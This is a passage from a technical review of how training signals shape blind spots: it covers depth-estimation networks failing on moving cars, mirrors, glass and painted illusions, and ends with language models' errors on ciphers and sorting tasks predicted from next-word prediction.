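The gloss might instead come from the depth of the reflections, which seem to float in front of the surface or behind it. To separate the two explanations, the team also made two objects with reflection depths that no real mirror would produce, one by exaggerating the reflections and the other by swapping the reflected rays for the two eyes. Thirteen people compared the four versions. They readily picked the painted object as the least glossy but split over which of the other three was the glossiest, with the exaggerated mirror slightly ahead. An object therefore didn't need physically correct depth to look glossy.

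In another experiment, six people saw only parts of the objects. When the team covered the regions that were hard to match, people struggled to tell shiny objects from matte ones, even though the differences in depth were still well above the smallest they could detect. When only the hard regions were visible, people did as well as they did with the whole object.

The team also made a matte-looking surface appear glossy by randomly distorting the two eyes' images in opposite directions. They tested 18 strengths of distortion on eleven people, who described the surface as matte when the distortion was small and glossy when it was moderate. When the distortion was too strong for them to merge the images, they saw two competing pictures. Poor matching alone does not produce gloss, however, because each eye's image must also look like a shiny surface.

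The photometric loss uses a poor match only to adjust the depth, whereas people can use it to revise their judgement of the material. In earlier work, the same researchers suggested that poor matches also help people disregard misleading depth. It is less clear that this would carry over to video, since the team saw movement instead of gloss when they viewed the distorted images one after the other.

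The makers of a depth network could also use poor matches to find likely errors, by looking for places where the loss stays high after training. This check should find the grey pixels around the chimney and the cars that outpace the camera, since no depth rebuilds them well. It would miss the flat mirror and the slower car ahead, because a wrong depth rebuilds both perfectly. A flat mirror also gives human eyes a clean match, so the reflected room seems to lie behind the glass.

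## What trained depth networks do in those scenes

The photometric loss can favour a wrong depth that the trained network never predicts. To find out which errors remain after training, researchers have to compare predicted distances with measured ones separately for each kind of region. The most detailed comparisons are for moving objects.

### Moving objects

KITTI is a collection of videos and laser scans recorded from a car in and around the German city of Karlsruhe. In *Unsupervised Monocular Depth Perception*, Jiang, Ding and colleagues (2021) outlined the moving objects in its 697 test images by hand and sorted them by how they moved. They then tested two versions of Monodepth2, the network of Godard and colleagues, one trained on video and the other on pairs of pictures that two cameras took at the same instant, so that nothing could move between them. Both versions have to cope with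 the varied appearance of cars and people, so the gap between their results is a rough estimate of the harm that movement does.

The table gives the average error as a share of the true distance, and the share of pixels whose predicted distance was within a factor of 1.25 of the true one.

| Region | Error, video | Error, two cameras | Within 1.25, video | Within 1.25, two cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
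| Still background | 11.0% | 10.7% | 88% | 87% |
| Slow vehicles | 17.2% | 14.4% | 80% | 79% |
| Oncoming or crossing vehicles | 18.6% | 15.8% | 73% | 82% |
| Vehicles at about the camera's speed | 26.4% | 14.7% | 67% | 85% |
| Cyclists | 22.5% | 18.3% | 70% | 73% |
| Pedestrians | 34.7% | 26.0% | 61% | 68% |

As expected from the loss, the gap is largest for vehicles that keep pace with the camera, and it almost disappears for the still background. The video version included a mask meant to remove such vehicles from training, so the unmasked loss would probably have produced larger errors. Pedestrians have the largest errors overall, but most of that error remains with two cameras. Even a network trained on measured distances did worse on pedestrians than on the background, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to pedestrians' varied appearance.

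These averages do not show whether a prediction was too near or too far. The evidence on direction consists of example images and general descriptions. Jiang and colleagues report that networks usually place vehicles moving at the camera's speed much too far away, and often place oncoming ones too near. Both errors match the forecast, but the team did not count how often each occurred. They suggest that earlier researchers overlooked the errors on oncoming cars because they are smaller. An estimate that is too near can be wrong by at most 100% of the true distance, while one that is too far has no such limit.

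Other studies define moving objects more loosely. *Instance-aware multi-object self-supervision for monocular depth prediction* (Boulahbal, Voicila and Comport, 2022) used recognition software to mark them in the same test images. The software marked 13.6% of the measured points, compared with 3.7% in Jiang and colleagues' hand labels. The software probably included parked cars, which would make the harm from movement look smaller than it is.

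### Why the errors are smaller than the loss allows

For a car approaching at the camera's own speed, the loss is lowest at half the true distance. But the network rarely predicted a distance that short. The video version's depth estimates were wrong by a factor of about 1.95 or more at only 7.4% of pixels on oncoming and crossing vehicles, compared with 7.7% for the two-camera version. The loss may still explain many of the moderate errors, since slower cars should produce smaller errors.

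One reason is that a moving car can look just like a parked one in the single photograph the trained network receives, and parked cars provide a correct training signal. Boulahbal and colleagues note that KITTI contains many parked cars, and suggest that networks apply what they learn from them to moving ones.

Jiang and colleagues add that most of each image is static, so training mainly improves the background and the network does not learn the exact false depth that would reconstruct each moving object. In one of their examples, most pixels had low photometric error after two passes through the training data, but a long tail of high errors barely shrank after that.

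If parked cars in the training videos reduce a network's errors on moving cars, errors should be larger for things that rarely stand still. Pedestrians and cyclists in KITTI are nearly always moving, and the gap between the two versions of Monodepth2 is larger for them than for slow or oncoming vehicles. *SC-DepthV3* (2022) reports a more extreme case. In BONN, a set of indoor videos, fast-moving objects appear in every training and test video. An earlier network, SC-Depth, had an average error on BONN of 70% on people and 18% on the still background. On TUM, a similar set, the figures were 51% and 18%. These results fit the explanation, but there is no two-camera version for comparison, so some of the error may arise because people's distance is hard to judge however the network is trained. A better test would be to remove the parked cars from a set of driving videos, retrain the network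 and see whether its errors on moving cars grow.

### Reflections, edges and plain surfaces

The evidence for reflective surfaces is less precise. Shi and colleagues found larger errors on images with reflective surfaces, but they averaged the errors over whole images, including the matte parts. Godard and colleagues show examples of their network failing on reflective, distorted and colour-saturated areas, and say that every method based on rebuilding images has trouble with surfaces that are not matte. The errors therefore occur where predicted, but their predicted size still needs to be tested on individual mirrors.

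At the edges of objects, the loss should make the network place the background too near, so that objects look too wide. Jiang and colleagues show a traffic sign that widens like this when they switch off one of their repairs. The effect is difficult to measure on KITTI because the usual reference distances are wrong in the same places. Spencer, Russell and colleagues (2022) explain in *Deconstructing Self-Supervised Monocular Reconstruction* that the laser scanner and the camera sit in different positions, so some background distances are assigned to objects in front.

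Spencer and colleagues built a test set, SYNS-Patches, from 1,175 images with dense laser scans of streets, woods, fields and rooms. The edges the networks predicted were typically about 3 pixels from a real edge, but real edges were on average at least 26 pixels from the nearest predicted one. The networks therefore missed many edges altogether, which is a different error from making objects too wide.

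On plain surfaces, the predicted depth should depend on the prior. This prior may not be the smoothness term, which would make a receding blank wall appear to face the camera. When Spencer and colleagues removed the term, the average error on corrected KITTI distances fell slightly, from 8.1% to 7.9%. They think modern networks already combine information from large areas of the image and so produce smooth depths without it. However, KITTI's street scenes are not a good test of blank walls.

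### Masking the misleading pixels

Godard and colleagues introduced two simple repairs in Monodepth2. The per-pixel minimum uses only the neighbouring frame that better matches each pixel, which relies on at least one of the two frames showing the point. Automatic masking drops a pixel from the loss if the unshifted neighbouring frame matches it at least as well as the shifted one. This removes cars that keep pace with the camera and whole frames in which the camera stands still.

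The table shows their tests on KITTI. The second measure gives more weight to large errors. The complete version also calculates the loss at full image resolution at every stage of the network.

| Version | Average error | Squared error measure |
|---|---|---|
| No repairs | 14.0% | 1.610 |
| Per-pixel minimum only | 12.2% | 1.081 |
| Automatic masking only | 12.4% | 0.936 |
| Complete | 11.5% | 0.903 |
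| Complete, without the minimum | 11.7% | 0.878 |
| Complete, without automatic masking | 12.0% | 1.097 |

Each repair helps a lot on its own, but removing the minimum from the complete version changes little. Automatic masking mostly reduces large errors, as expected if it removes the holes of infinite depth. Whole-image averages hide much of the benefit to moving objects, which cover only 3.7% of the measured pixels. Halving Monodepth2's error on these objects would lower its average error over the whole image by 0.4 percentage points. *Mining Supervision for Dynamic Regions in Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) also reports that better depth for moving objects barely improved the whole-image score.

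The per-pixel minimum fails when a point is hidden in both neighbouring frames. Schellevis (2019), in *Improving Self-Supervised Single View Depth Estimation by Masking Occlusion*, gives the example of a patch of road between a car and one tailgating it. Schellevis used the predicted depths to find and drop such points, which lowered the average error from 11.4% to 11.3%. This gain is no larger than the difference between Schellevis's run of Monodepth2 and the published result, so it could be chance. A version that dropped hidden points but averaged the visible views did worse, at 11.7%. Schellevis noticed that the minimum also ignores some of the mismatches that moving objects cause, though it was not designed to.

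Masking a moving car removes a misleading training signal but doesn't supply a correct one. Every depth for the masked pixels gives the same photometric loss, so the network's predictions there depend on what it learned from parked cars and the surroundings. This works less well for objects that are rarely stationary in the training data.

Automatic masking also misses many misleading pixels. In the earlier example, a car 20 m ahead that moves half as fast as the camera grows in the image between frames, and a depth of 40 m rebuilds it perfectly. The rebuilt frame matches better than the unshifted one, so the mask keeps the car in the loss. It keeps a room reflected in a flat mirror for the same reason. The per-pixel minimum doesn't help either, because the wrong depth fits both neighbouring frames.

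Jiang and colleagues dropped pixels whose photometric error was unusually high. This reduced the average depth error on oncoming and crossing vehicles from 19.0% to 17.4%. They acknowledge that the method cannot remove cars moving at about the camera's speed, because a false depth gives those cars an ordinary photometric error.

Learned uncertainty has the same weakness. The network predicts a second number, σ, for each pixel, and a common form of the loss is

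e/σ + log σ

where e is the photometric error. For a given e, this is lowest when σ = e. A pixel that never matches well therefore gets a large σ and has less influence on training. A mirror that matches perfectly at the wrong depth gets a small σ and has more influence. When Spencer and colleagues retrained older methods under equal conditions, learned uncertainty gave an average error of 10.5% on corrected KITTI distances. An older method, in which the network learns a mask of pixels to ignore, gave 10.7%, and Godard and colleagues' repairs gave 8.8%.

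### Estimating how objects move

A program can estimate the movement of moving objects instead of ignoring them. Boulahbal and colleagues used a network trained on labelled street scenes to outline each object, then estimated a separate movement for each one. This lowered the average error on KITTI from 12.0% to 11.3%. The results fluctuated during training and they reported the best one, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

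Their method assumes that each object moves as a rigid body, which suits cars better than pedestrians. It also doesn't determine the object's distance. In the earlier example, the camera advances 1 m while the car 20 m ahead advances 0.5 m. A car 10 m away that advances 0.75 m would grow by the same proportion in the image, and so would a parked car 40 m away. If both distance and movement can vary, all three fit equally well. Estimating movement therefore also removes the misleading signal from that region without providing information about distance.

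Something else has to determine the distance. *Dyna-DM* (2022) notes that most objects in the usual training data are still, which biases the estimated movements towards zero and can cause large depth errors. That bias would bring back the 40 m answer. *From-Ground-To-Objects* (2023) uses the ground where an object stands as a guide to the object's distance. This training reduced the HR-Depth network's error from 16.5% to 11.7% on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with many moving objects. The method relies on objects touching the ground and on correct depth for the ground. Road depth is usually correct because roads are still and mostly matte, but it may be wrong when the road is wet.

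### Repairs for reflective surfaces

Reflections need a different fix because the false match can be perfect. *SHADeS* reports that some earlier endoscopy methods detect highlights with a separate program and drop them from the loss, or learn to fill in the tissue texture underneath. *SHADeS* separates the effects of reflection from the rest of the image. These methods need to recognise a reflection. A small white highlight on wet tissue is easy to spot, but a large, clean mirror can look like an opening into another room.

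Fan and colleagues use a different signal in *GIFT*. They group pictures that have the same geometry but show a surface with different appearances, and train the network to predict the same depth for that surface in each picture. A network could satisfy this rule by predicting one constant depth everywhere, so they also keep its predictions outside the surface close to those of a frozen copy of the original network. They report clear improvements on Booster, a benchmark that includes such surfaces. Consistency alone cannot determine which of several conflicting depths is correct, so the method still depends on what the original network had learned.

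### Reading distance from the ground

The photometric loss scores a predicted distance but does not determine which clues the network uses to predict it. Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, investigated this in MonoDepth, a predecessor of Monodepth2 trained on pairs of pictures from two cameras. A network could judge a car's distance from its size in the image or from the point where it meets the road. On a flat road, the second method uses

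Z = f·Y/y

where Y is the camera's height and y is the distance in pixels from the horizon down to the object's lowest point. With f = 500 and a camera 1.5 m above the road, an object whose lowest point is 50 pixels below the horizon is 15 m away.

Van Dijk and de Croon cut cars out of KITTI images and pasted them into others. When they changed both size and position to imitate a greater distance, the network's estimates were close to correct. When they changed only the position, it slightly overestimated the distance. When they changed only the size, the estimate did not change. In the published version, they examined four networks, and all of them used the vertical position of familiar objects rather than their size.

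This clue is reliable only if the network locates the horizon correctly. Tilting the camera shifts the whole image up or down, but MonoDepth's estimated horizon moved only 60% to 70% as far as the real one. If the image shifted down by 10 pixels and the estimated horizon moved only 7, the formula would place an object at 15 m about 1 m too near. An object at 75 m, whose lowest point is only 10 pixels below the real horizon, would appear to be at 58 m.

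A more serious problem was that the network did not reliably detect unfamiliar obstacles. When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road, its depth map showed flat road in their place. Detection seemed to depend on a strong edge at the object's bottom and sides. Familiar colours and shapes were not essential, since the network did detect a plain black triangle. Cars in KITTI nearly always have a dark shadow underneath, and when such a shadow was added to the fridge and the dog, the network detected them, though it detected the fridge only up to the line between its two doors.

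The assumptions behind the photometric loss do not predict this failure. A real fridge on the road does not move, and a matte one would give a correct signal from both cameras. If the training images contained enough such objects, the loss would penalise the network for missing them. More varied data should help here, although it would not help with mirrors. To forecast the error, one would need to know that in the training data the camera always sat at the same height above a fairly flat road and nearly every obstacle had a shadow.

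### Beyond the road

Spencer and colleagues retrained 16 depth methods with the same modern network and similar settings, three times each, and found much smaller differences between them than the original papers had reported. One of the oldest, a two-camera method from 2016, was among the best. Much of the apparent progress had come from better networks, since updating the network alone improved older methods by about 25%.

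All of the methods did far worse away from the road. Monodepth2, trained on video, had an average error of 8.8% on corrected KITTI distances and 30% on SYNS-Patches, even after the researchers rescaled each predicted depth map to match the true distances. The methods did particularly badly in woods and other natural scenes. Woods are mostly still, matte and full of texture, so the photometric loss should work fairly well there, but the networks had trained only on driving scenes. Their reliance on where objects touch the ground may also have contributed, because many of the new scenes have no flat road. Training the same networks on woodland video with the same loss would show how much of the error comes from the data.

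## How blind spots change when the depth signal changes

Many depth networks learn from labels instead of rebuilt pictures. A label gives the distance for each pixel and comes from a sensor, a calculation or a computer-generated scene. Each kind of label is wrong in different places, so if the training signal causes a network's blind spots, training the same network on another kind of label should move them.

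### Four sources of depth labels

**Laser scanners and time-of-flight cameras** send out light and time its return. Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so it returns from a wall 3 m away after 20 nanoseconds. In a common variant (described in *ActiveStereoNet*, 2018), the camera sends out modulated light and combines several measurements into one depth map. These methods assume that the light bounces once, off the nearest surface, and returns directly, but glass lets light through and mirrors send it elsewhere. *Is my Depth Ground-Truth Good Enough?* (Jung, Ruhkamp and colleagues, 2022) reports that these sensors place reflective and translucent materials too far away, and that repeated bounces distort the readings in corners.

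**Stereo matching** finds the same point in two pictures taken by side-by-side cameras and uses the shift in its position to calculate its distance. Like the photometric loss, it has trouble with blank walls, repeated patterns and mirrors, but it can handle moving objects if both cameras take their pictures at the same time. Active stereo projects an infrared pattern onto the scene to give blank walls some texture, but glass remains a problem. In *OptiGeo* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the depth readings from a camera of this type pointed at glass doors were missing, fragmented or shifted towards the background.

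**Reconstruction from many photographs**, or structure from motion, matches points across the pictures and calculates where the points and the cameras were. It assumes a still scene, so people and cars that move between pictures get wrong distances or none. Blank surfaces have few points to match.

**Synthetic scenes** come from graphics software, which records the exact distance to every surface, including a glass vase. The labels are correct, but the pictures may not resemble the ones the network will be used on.

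| Source | Where labels are missing or wrong | Expected blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Laser and time of flight | Glass, mirrors, corners | Glass and mirrors too far away |
| Stereo matching | Blank walls, repeated patterns, glass, mirrors | Mirrors too far away, blank walls set by the prior |
| Many photographs | Moving objects, blank surfaces | People and vehicles |
| Synthetic scenes | Almost nowhere | Kinds of scene that the software does not produce |

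Training skips pixels with missing depth labels, so the model learns nothing from them, but wrong labels stay in training and mislead it. Liu and colleagues note that data cleaning often fails to remove wrong labels on glass because they look like ordinary distances. The size of the resulting error depends on the loss and on how often the sensor misses the glass.

### Replacing real labels with synthetic ones

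In *Depth Anything V2*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2024) argued that depth networks should stop learning from labels from real images. They showed that sensors fail on transparent objects, stereo matching fails on plain or repetitive patterns, and photo reconstruction fails on moving objects. They also showed that networks trained on such labels make similar mistakes. Real labels also blur fine structures such as leaves and chair legs.

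Their method has three steps:

1. Train a large network, the teacher, on 595,000 synthetic images.
2. Use the teacher to estimate depth for 62 million real photographs.
3. Train smaller networks, the students, on those photographs with the teacher's estimates as labels.

The second step compensates for the narrow range of scenes in synthetic images. When trained only on these images, the teacher placed clouds too near and gave a person's head a different depth from the body. Yang and colleagues had expected such failures because their synthetic scenes contained no people and little variety of sky. Changing the labels therefore introduced new errors, which came from gaps in the training images rather than from incorrect depth labels.

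The main evidence on glass comes from a 2024 contest in estimating depth for transparent and reflective surfaces. Without any training on the contest's images, Depth Anything V2 scored 83.6% on a measure of how many pixels have a predicted depth close to the true depth. The first version, which learned partly from 1.5 million real labels, scored 53.5%, and MiDaS, an older network, scored 25.9%. The second version also had a larger teacher, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the change in labels.

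The two versions did about equally well on five standard test sets. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the tests, some of which contain the same errors as the training labels, such as wrong distances for mirrors. They built a new test, DA-2K, from photographs in which people had marked the nearer of two points. The large student chose correctly for 97.1% of about 2,000 pairs, compared with 88.5% for the first version.

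*OptiGeo* returns to sensor labels, but only to convert its teacher's estimates into distances. The teacher also learns from synthetic scenes alone, and its depth estimates for a real photograph are relative, so they need a scale a and a shift b. *OptiGeo* fits a and b to bring a·(teacher's depth) + b as close as possible to the sensor's readings, drops the 10% of pixels that disagree most, and fits again. It then uses the teacher's rescaled depth as the label for the whole picture. If the sensor reads 3 m through a pane of glass that the teacher places at 1 m, that pixel probably drops out of the fit, and its new label is about 1 m.

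Liu and colleagues also added 7,000 computer-generated indoor images, many of them showing cups and wineglasses on tables. On a test with real transparent objects, their small network placed 97.9% of pixels within 10% of the true distance. MoGe-2 and Depth Anything 3, two much larger networks from 2025, reached 97.1% and 93.1%. These figures count all the pixels in each picture, and most of those pixels don't show glass.

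The difference was clearer when a walking robot had to get past transparent obstacles. It reached the goal in 10% of 60 attempts with its own depth camera, and in 78% with a version of the new network. The network can still fail on large glass doors and windows, where few clues to the glass are visible in the picture. Correct labels alone cannot solve this problem, as with the pane that looks like an open doorway.

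### Painted pits and real mirrors

For *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected almost 3,000 scenes and 200,000 images of things that look deeper than they are. The images cover five types of illusion: paintings on walls and floors, printed or drawn pictures, videos on screens, holograms, and mirrors.

We can predict from geometry which of these should fool which method. Suppose two cameras stand 10 cm apart, with a focal length of 500 pixels. A chalk drawing on a surface 2 m away shows a pit whose bottom seems to be 5 m away. The chalk shifts by 25 pixels between the two pictures, as anything 2 m away does, so stereo matching gives the right depth. A mirror at the same distance fools stereo matching just as it fools the photometric loss, because its reflections shift like objects farther away than the mirror.

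A network given a single photograph cannot measure either shift. From the right viewpoint, a good drawing of a pit looks just like a pit, so the network relies on its prior, which favors a real pit because most things that look like pits are pits. The prior can help with mirrors, since a frame on a wall suggests a flat surface, but the depth foundation models in *GIFT* still placed the reflected room behind the wall.

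Yao and colleagues tested the methods on painted, printed and replayed illusions together, using 617 real images from 72 scenes, and did not report a separate score for each type. They had no real recordings of holograms or mirrors, so they used the Booster benchmark to test the methods on mirrors. The table shows the average error in the estimated shift, measured in pixels, and the percentage of image pixels where that error is above 2 pixels.

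| Method | Flat illusions, average error | Flat illusions, above 2 pixels | Booster's transparent regions, average error | Booster's transparent regions, above 2 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 (one image) | 5.8 | 61% | 7.2 | 78% |
| Depth Pro, rescaled (one image) | 4.4 | 45% | 6.0 | 64% |
| RAFT-Stereo (two images) | 1.6 | 24% | 9.6 | 68% |
| MochaStereo (two images) | 1.8 | 25% | 9.2 | 67% |
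| Yao and colleagues' combination | 1.8 | 27% | 7.3 | 57% |

Stereo methods clearly did better on the flat illusions. The advantage of single-image methods on the transparent regions is less certain. Depth Anything V2 had a lower average error than the stereo methods but more pixels with errors above 2. Depth Pro did slightly better than stereo on both measures, but only after the researchers used the true distances to set its scale.

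These scores combine mirrors and glass, but *Booster* (2023) reports them separately. Its best stereo network had an average error three times as large on mirrors as on transparent objects. Its best single-image network did worse on transparent objects than on mirrors, both before and after further training. The paper attributes this to single-image networks' reliance on context, since a transparent object lets the background show as if nothing were in front of it.

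The geometry therefore predicted the pattern mostly through the evidence each method receives in use, rather than through its training labels. A stereo network given only one picture would have no shift to measure, however good its labels had been. Networks that receive several views can still fail. DUSt3R and VGGT, two large networks built to compare views, had average errors of 6.7 and 6.2 pixels on the flat illusions, about as bad as Depth Anything V2. Yao and colleagues conclude that these networks rely heavily on cues within single images.

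Their own system combines stereo matching with single-image depth estimation. One branch matches the two pictures, while a frozen copy of Depth Anything V2 estimates relative depth from the left one. A vision-language model receives that picture, both depth maps and a question about whether the scene contains mirrors, glass or similar objects. Another network uses the model's internal features to help map where stereo matching is reliable. The system uses the reliable areas to set the scale of the single-image depth, then merges the two depth maps.

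On the transparent regions, the stereo branch alone had an average error of 15.1 pixels. Simply merging in the single-image depth reduced this to 8.4, and using the vision-language model reduced it to 7.3. The system kept nearly all of stereo's accuracy on flat illusions, although it had also trained on other examples of them.

### Measuring depth that is not there

Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025), in *The 3D Mirage*, focused on networks that estimate depth from a single image and on illusions that appear on flat surfaces. They collected 468 photographs of street paintings, murals and advertisements, about 80% of them outdoors, and outlined each illusion by hand. They also made four crops of each photograph that removed some or all of the surroundings. In one example, Depth Anything V2 correctly predicted that a patterned road was flat from the whole scene, but predicted obstacles from the crop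 alone.

The photographs have no measured distances, so the team scored how much the predicted surface bends. For three neighbouring pixels with depths a, b and c, a simple measure of bending is a − 2b + c. Depths of 2, 2.1 and 2.2 give 0, because the surface slopes evenly, while 2, 2.5 and 2 give −1. The team rescaled the depths inside the illusion to a common range, then added up the strongest tenth of the bending, once for the full photograph and once for the crop. If these two sums were 300 and 400 for every pair, each pair would have a length of √(300² + 400²) = 500. The final score adds the length of the average pair to the average length of the pairs, which here gives 500 + 500 = 1,000.

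To check that the score responds to illusions, the researchers used an image editor to replace the paintings in four scenes with ordinary textures. The score was about 861 for the originals and 54 for the edited versions, and adding noise to the edited versions raised it to at most 65. The sample is small, and the edits may have removed strong lines and contrasts along with the illusions. A flat surface with a bold pattern that does not suggest depth would be a stricter control.

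The team tested 17 versions of seven kinds of network, and all of them predicted false depth on the flat surfaces. Scores ranged from 460 for the smallest version of the original Depth Anything to 2,083 for DepthFM, which generates depth maps by a method related to image generation. The large version of Depth Anything V2 scored 995, about twice its predecessor's 495. V2 gave better results on glass than its predecessor but more false depth in paintings. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to V2's sharper output, which shows false shapes in more detail, rather than to the new training data alone.

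They then repaired Depth Anything V2 by training a small set of added weights, about 1% of the network's size. The new loss penalised bending inside the outlined illusions and pulled the depth there towards planes fitted to the surrounding surface. Elsewhere, it kept the output close to the original network's. The score fell from 995 to 59, and accuracy on DA-2K stayed at 96%. On Yao and colleagues' flat illusions, which the network had not trained on, the average error fell from 5.8 to 1.75 pixels, almost as low as the stereo methods' error.

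The bending score alone is a poor guide to a good repair, because a network that flattens everything gets an excellent score. When the team retrained the network's whole encoder, the part that extracts features from the image, the score fell even further, to 28, but accuracy on DA-2K dropped to 59%, not far above guessing.

The successful repair shows that a single photograph usually contains some clue that a painting is flat. It does not show that the original signal caused the error, because the repair added new pictures as well as a new loss. A shortage of painted streets in the training data would explain the result equally well. Depth Anything V2's students may also have had a misleading signal. Yao and colleagues used the finished network to label their web videos and found its depth in the illusions "completely wrong", so they marked these areas and replaced the depth with the plane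 of the surrounding surface. If the teacher makes the same mistake, its labels would pass the mistake on to the students for any paintings among the 62 million photographs.

### Changing only the labels

The two versions of Depth Anything differ in their labels, images and teachers, and single-image and stereo networks differ in their inputs. Studies that keep the same images and network and change only the labels provide better evidence of how the signal affects blind spots.

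Yang and colleagues trained one network on an indoor collection called DIML with its original labels, and another on the same images with the teacher's labels. The first scored 80.2% on DA-2K and the second scored 89.7%. Labels therefore matter a great deal, but the score covers all kinds of scene and doesn't isolate glass. The teacher's labels are also sharper and more complete, so the improvement may not come from how they treat glass.

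Liu and colleagues trained a small network twice on a mixture of real and synthetic indoor images, first using the sensor's labels for the real images and then using the teacher's. With the teacher's labels, the average error on real transparent objects fell from 2.74% to 2.24% of the true distance. Across six general test sets, it barely changed, from 8.03% to 7.94%. The largest gain among those six was on Jung and colleagues' collection, which contains many reflective and transparent household objects. The teacher's labels therefore helped most where the sensor's labels were likely to be wrong, as the signal explanation predicts.

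The exact size of the gain is uncertain. The 2.24% figure comes from dropping 10% of the pixels when setting the scale. Dropping 5% gave 2.51% and dropping 15% gave 2.72%, the latter hardly better than the sensor's labels. This uneven pattern suggests that some of the difference is due to chance, although all six settings tested beat the original labels.

Jung and colleagues ran the most direct test. They mounted several depth sensors on a robot arm, recorded 13 indoor scenes, and trained the same kind of network on labels from different sensors. To get nearly exact distances for comparison, they scanned every object beforehand, coating the difficult ones with a spray that later vanishes, and used the arm to measure where each object stood. The network trained on the time-of-flight camera's labels reproduced that camera's errors on glass and reflective objects. Three test scenes give little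 indication of how large such errors are elsewhere, but the choice of scenes and the architecture can't easily explain why the errors follow the sensor. There is therefore good evidence that labels cause blind spots for glass and shiny objects, though none of these experiments tested painted illusions.

Another way to change the labels is to disguise the difficult objects. *Learning Depth Estimation for Transparent and Mirror Surfaces* (2023) replaces glass and mirrors in a photograph with opaque, textured shapes and runs an existing depth network on the altered picture. The predicted depth becomes the label for the original photograph. Both single-image and stereo networks improved greatly on Booster's transparent and mirror surfaces after further training on these labels. That training also gave them more examples of glass and mirrors, which might have helped by itself. A useful control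 would train the networks on the same photographs with uncorrected labels from a time-of-flight camera. If the better labels caused the improvement, the control training should leave the blind spot in place or make it worse.

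## Language-model errors predicted from next-word prediction and grading

The text that language models first learn from needs no human labeling, because the right answer at each point in a document is the word that comes next. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the real next word, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each word follows in such text.

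Training on next-word prediction leads to correct answers only where the correct answer is also the likely text. Researchers have used this limitation to predict errors on tasks with unlikely answers and on rarely mentioned facts.

### Starting from the problem that training poses

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) proposed asking what problem a system was trained to solve, then working out where it should fail when people use it for something else. (Autoregression means next-word prediction.) Biologists use similar reasoning to predict that Clark's nutcrackers, which live on thousands of seeds they bury and find again months later, should have good spatial memory. The birds do beat species that depend less on stored seeds in memory tests. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, add that a model's training objective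 is a good starting point because people wrote it, whereas the learned weights are hard to interpret.

McCoy and colleagues predicted that a model's accuracy would depend on how probable the answer is as a piece of text, how common the task is on the Internet and, more weakly, how probable the input is. They expected this even for tasks where a simple rule fixes the answer and probability is irrelevant. Their argument uses Bayes' rule:

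P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

The first factor on the right is how well an output accounts for the input. The second is a prior that favours common text, much as the prior in models of human vision favours slow movement.

One test message in rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, decodes to a sentence about building "a bridge of their owl". For a perfect decoder, the likelihood of the coded word is 1 if the original was "owl" and 0 if it was "own", so the prior has no effect. But a trained network rarely learns an exact zero. If it puts the likelihoods at 0.9 and 0.01, and "own" is 1,000 times more probable than "owl" in that sentence, the odds in favour of "own" are 0.01 × 1,000 to 0.9, or about 11 to 1. These numbers are invented, but GPT-4 did write "own". McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should look as if it calculated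 the likelihood and the prior separately, not that it does so.

### Ciphers, word lists and sorting

The team varied the probability of the answer by taking 100 sentences from a news site, replacing some words with unlikely ones and then shuffling the words. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the rot-13 messages when the answer was an original sentence and 13% when it was a shuffled one. The table lists some of their other tests on GPT-4.

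| Task | More probable case | Accuracy | Less probable case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | News sentence | 51% | Shuffled words | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | News sentence | 97% | Shuffled words | 53% |
| Swap "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | News sentence | 83% | Shuffled words | 2% |
| Decode other shifts | 3 letters | 76% | 2 letters | 2% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical | 80% | Reverse alphabetical | 32% |
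| Sort numbers | Descending | 80% | Ascending | 82% |

Difficulty cannot explain the result for the shift ciphers, since moving two letters is no harder than moving three. Julius Caesar used a shift of three, so explanations of ciphers often use it too. In the sorting tests, numbers serve as a control for words. In a large collection of web text, alphabetical order is about 150 times as common as its reverse, but descending order is only about 1.5 times as common as ascending order. The forecast is therefore a large gap between the two orders for words and almost none for numbers, and the team found this pattern.

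They also predicted particular wrong answers. They changed one word in each news sentence to a similar but implausible one, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the plausible word more often than the correct one. For example, the models changed "otters" to "others" and "a very beige responsibility" to "a very big responsibility".

Some results were weaker. When forming a word from the first letters of seven others, GPT-4 scored 76% for common words and 67% for rare ones. The probability of the input did not significantly affect how well GPT-3.5 wrote in rot-13. GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three than with rot-13, even though rot-13 is the most common shift in the web text. The team could only estimate frequencies from public collections, so GPT-4's real training data may have differed. They also chose tasks likely to cause errors, so the results do not show how often the problem affects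 ordinary use.

Wherever a coded message and its solution appear together in the training text, the correct decoding gets the lowest loss. But rare ciphers appear so seldom that the training signal gives the model little information about them, so the model relies on its prior. More examples should therefore help, as should training that rewards correct answers directly.

### A model trained to reason

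OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, had extra training by reinforcement learning, which taught it to work through problems in steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on an early version of o1. This version decoded 92% of the messages with the most probable answers and 47% of those with the least probable. Both figures were far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them was 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

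Performance improved more on rare tasks. GPT-4 scored only 3% at forming a word from the second letters of other words, while o1 scored 99.9%. A score that high can hide a remaining weakness, so the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that began with "i". The model again did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. Its hidden reasoning was also longer when the answer was improbable. For ciphers and acronyms, it used far more reasoning on the rare version of the task than on the common one, even though its accuracy was nearly the same. Three other pairs of tasks showed no such difference.

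Neither study covers a model released after 2024, so their percentages are certainly out of date and don't show how large the effect is in 2026 models. A model that can write and run a short program can decode any shift cipher exactly, however strange the message, and McCoy and colleagues mention this as a possible remedy. To test for the effect in a current model, researchers would need tasks on which it still makes mistakes, or a measure of how much reasoning it uses on tasks it gets right.

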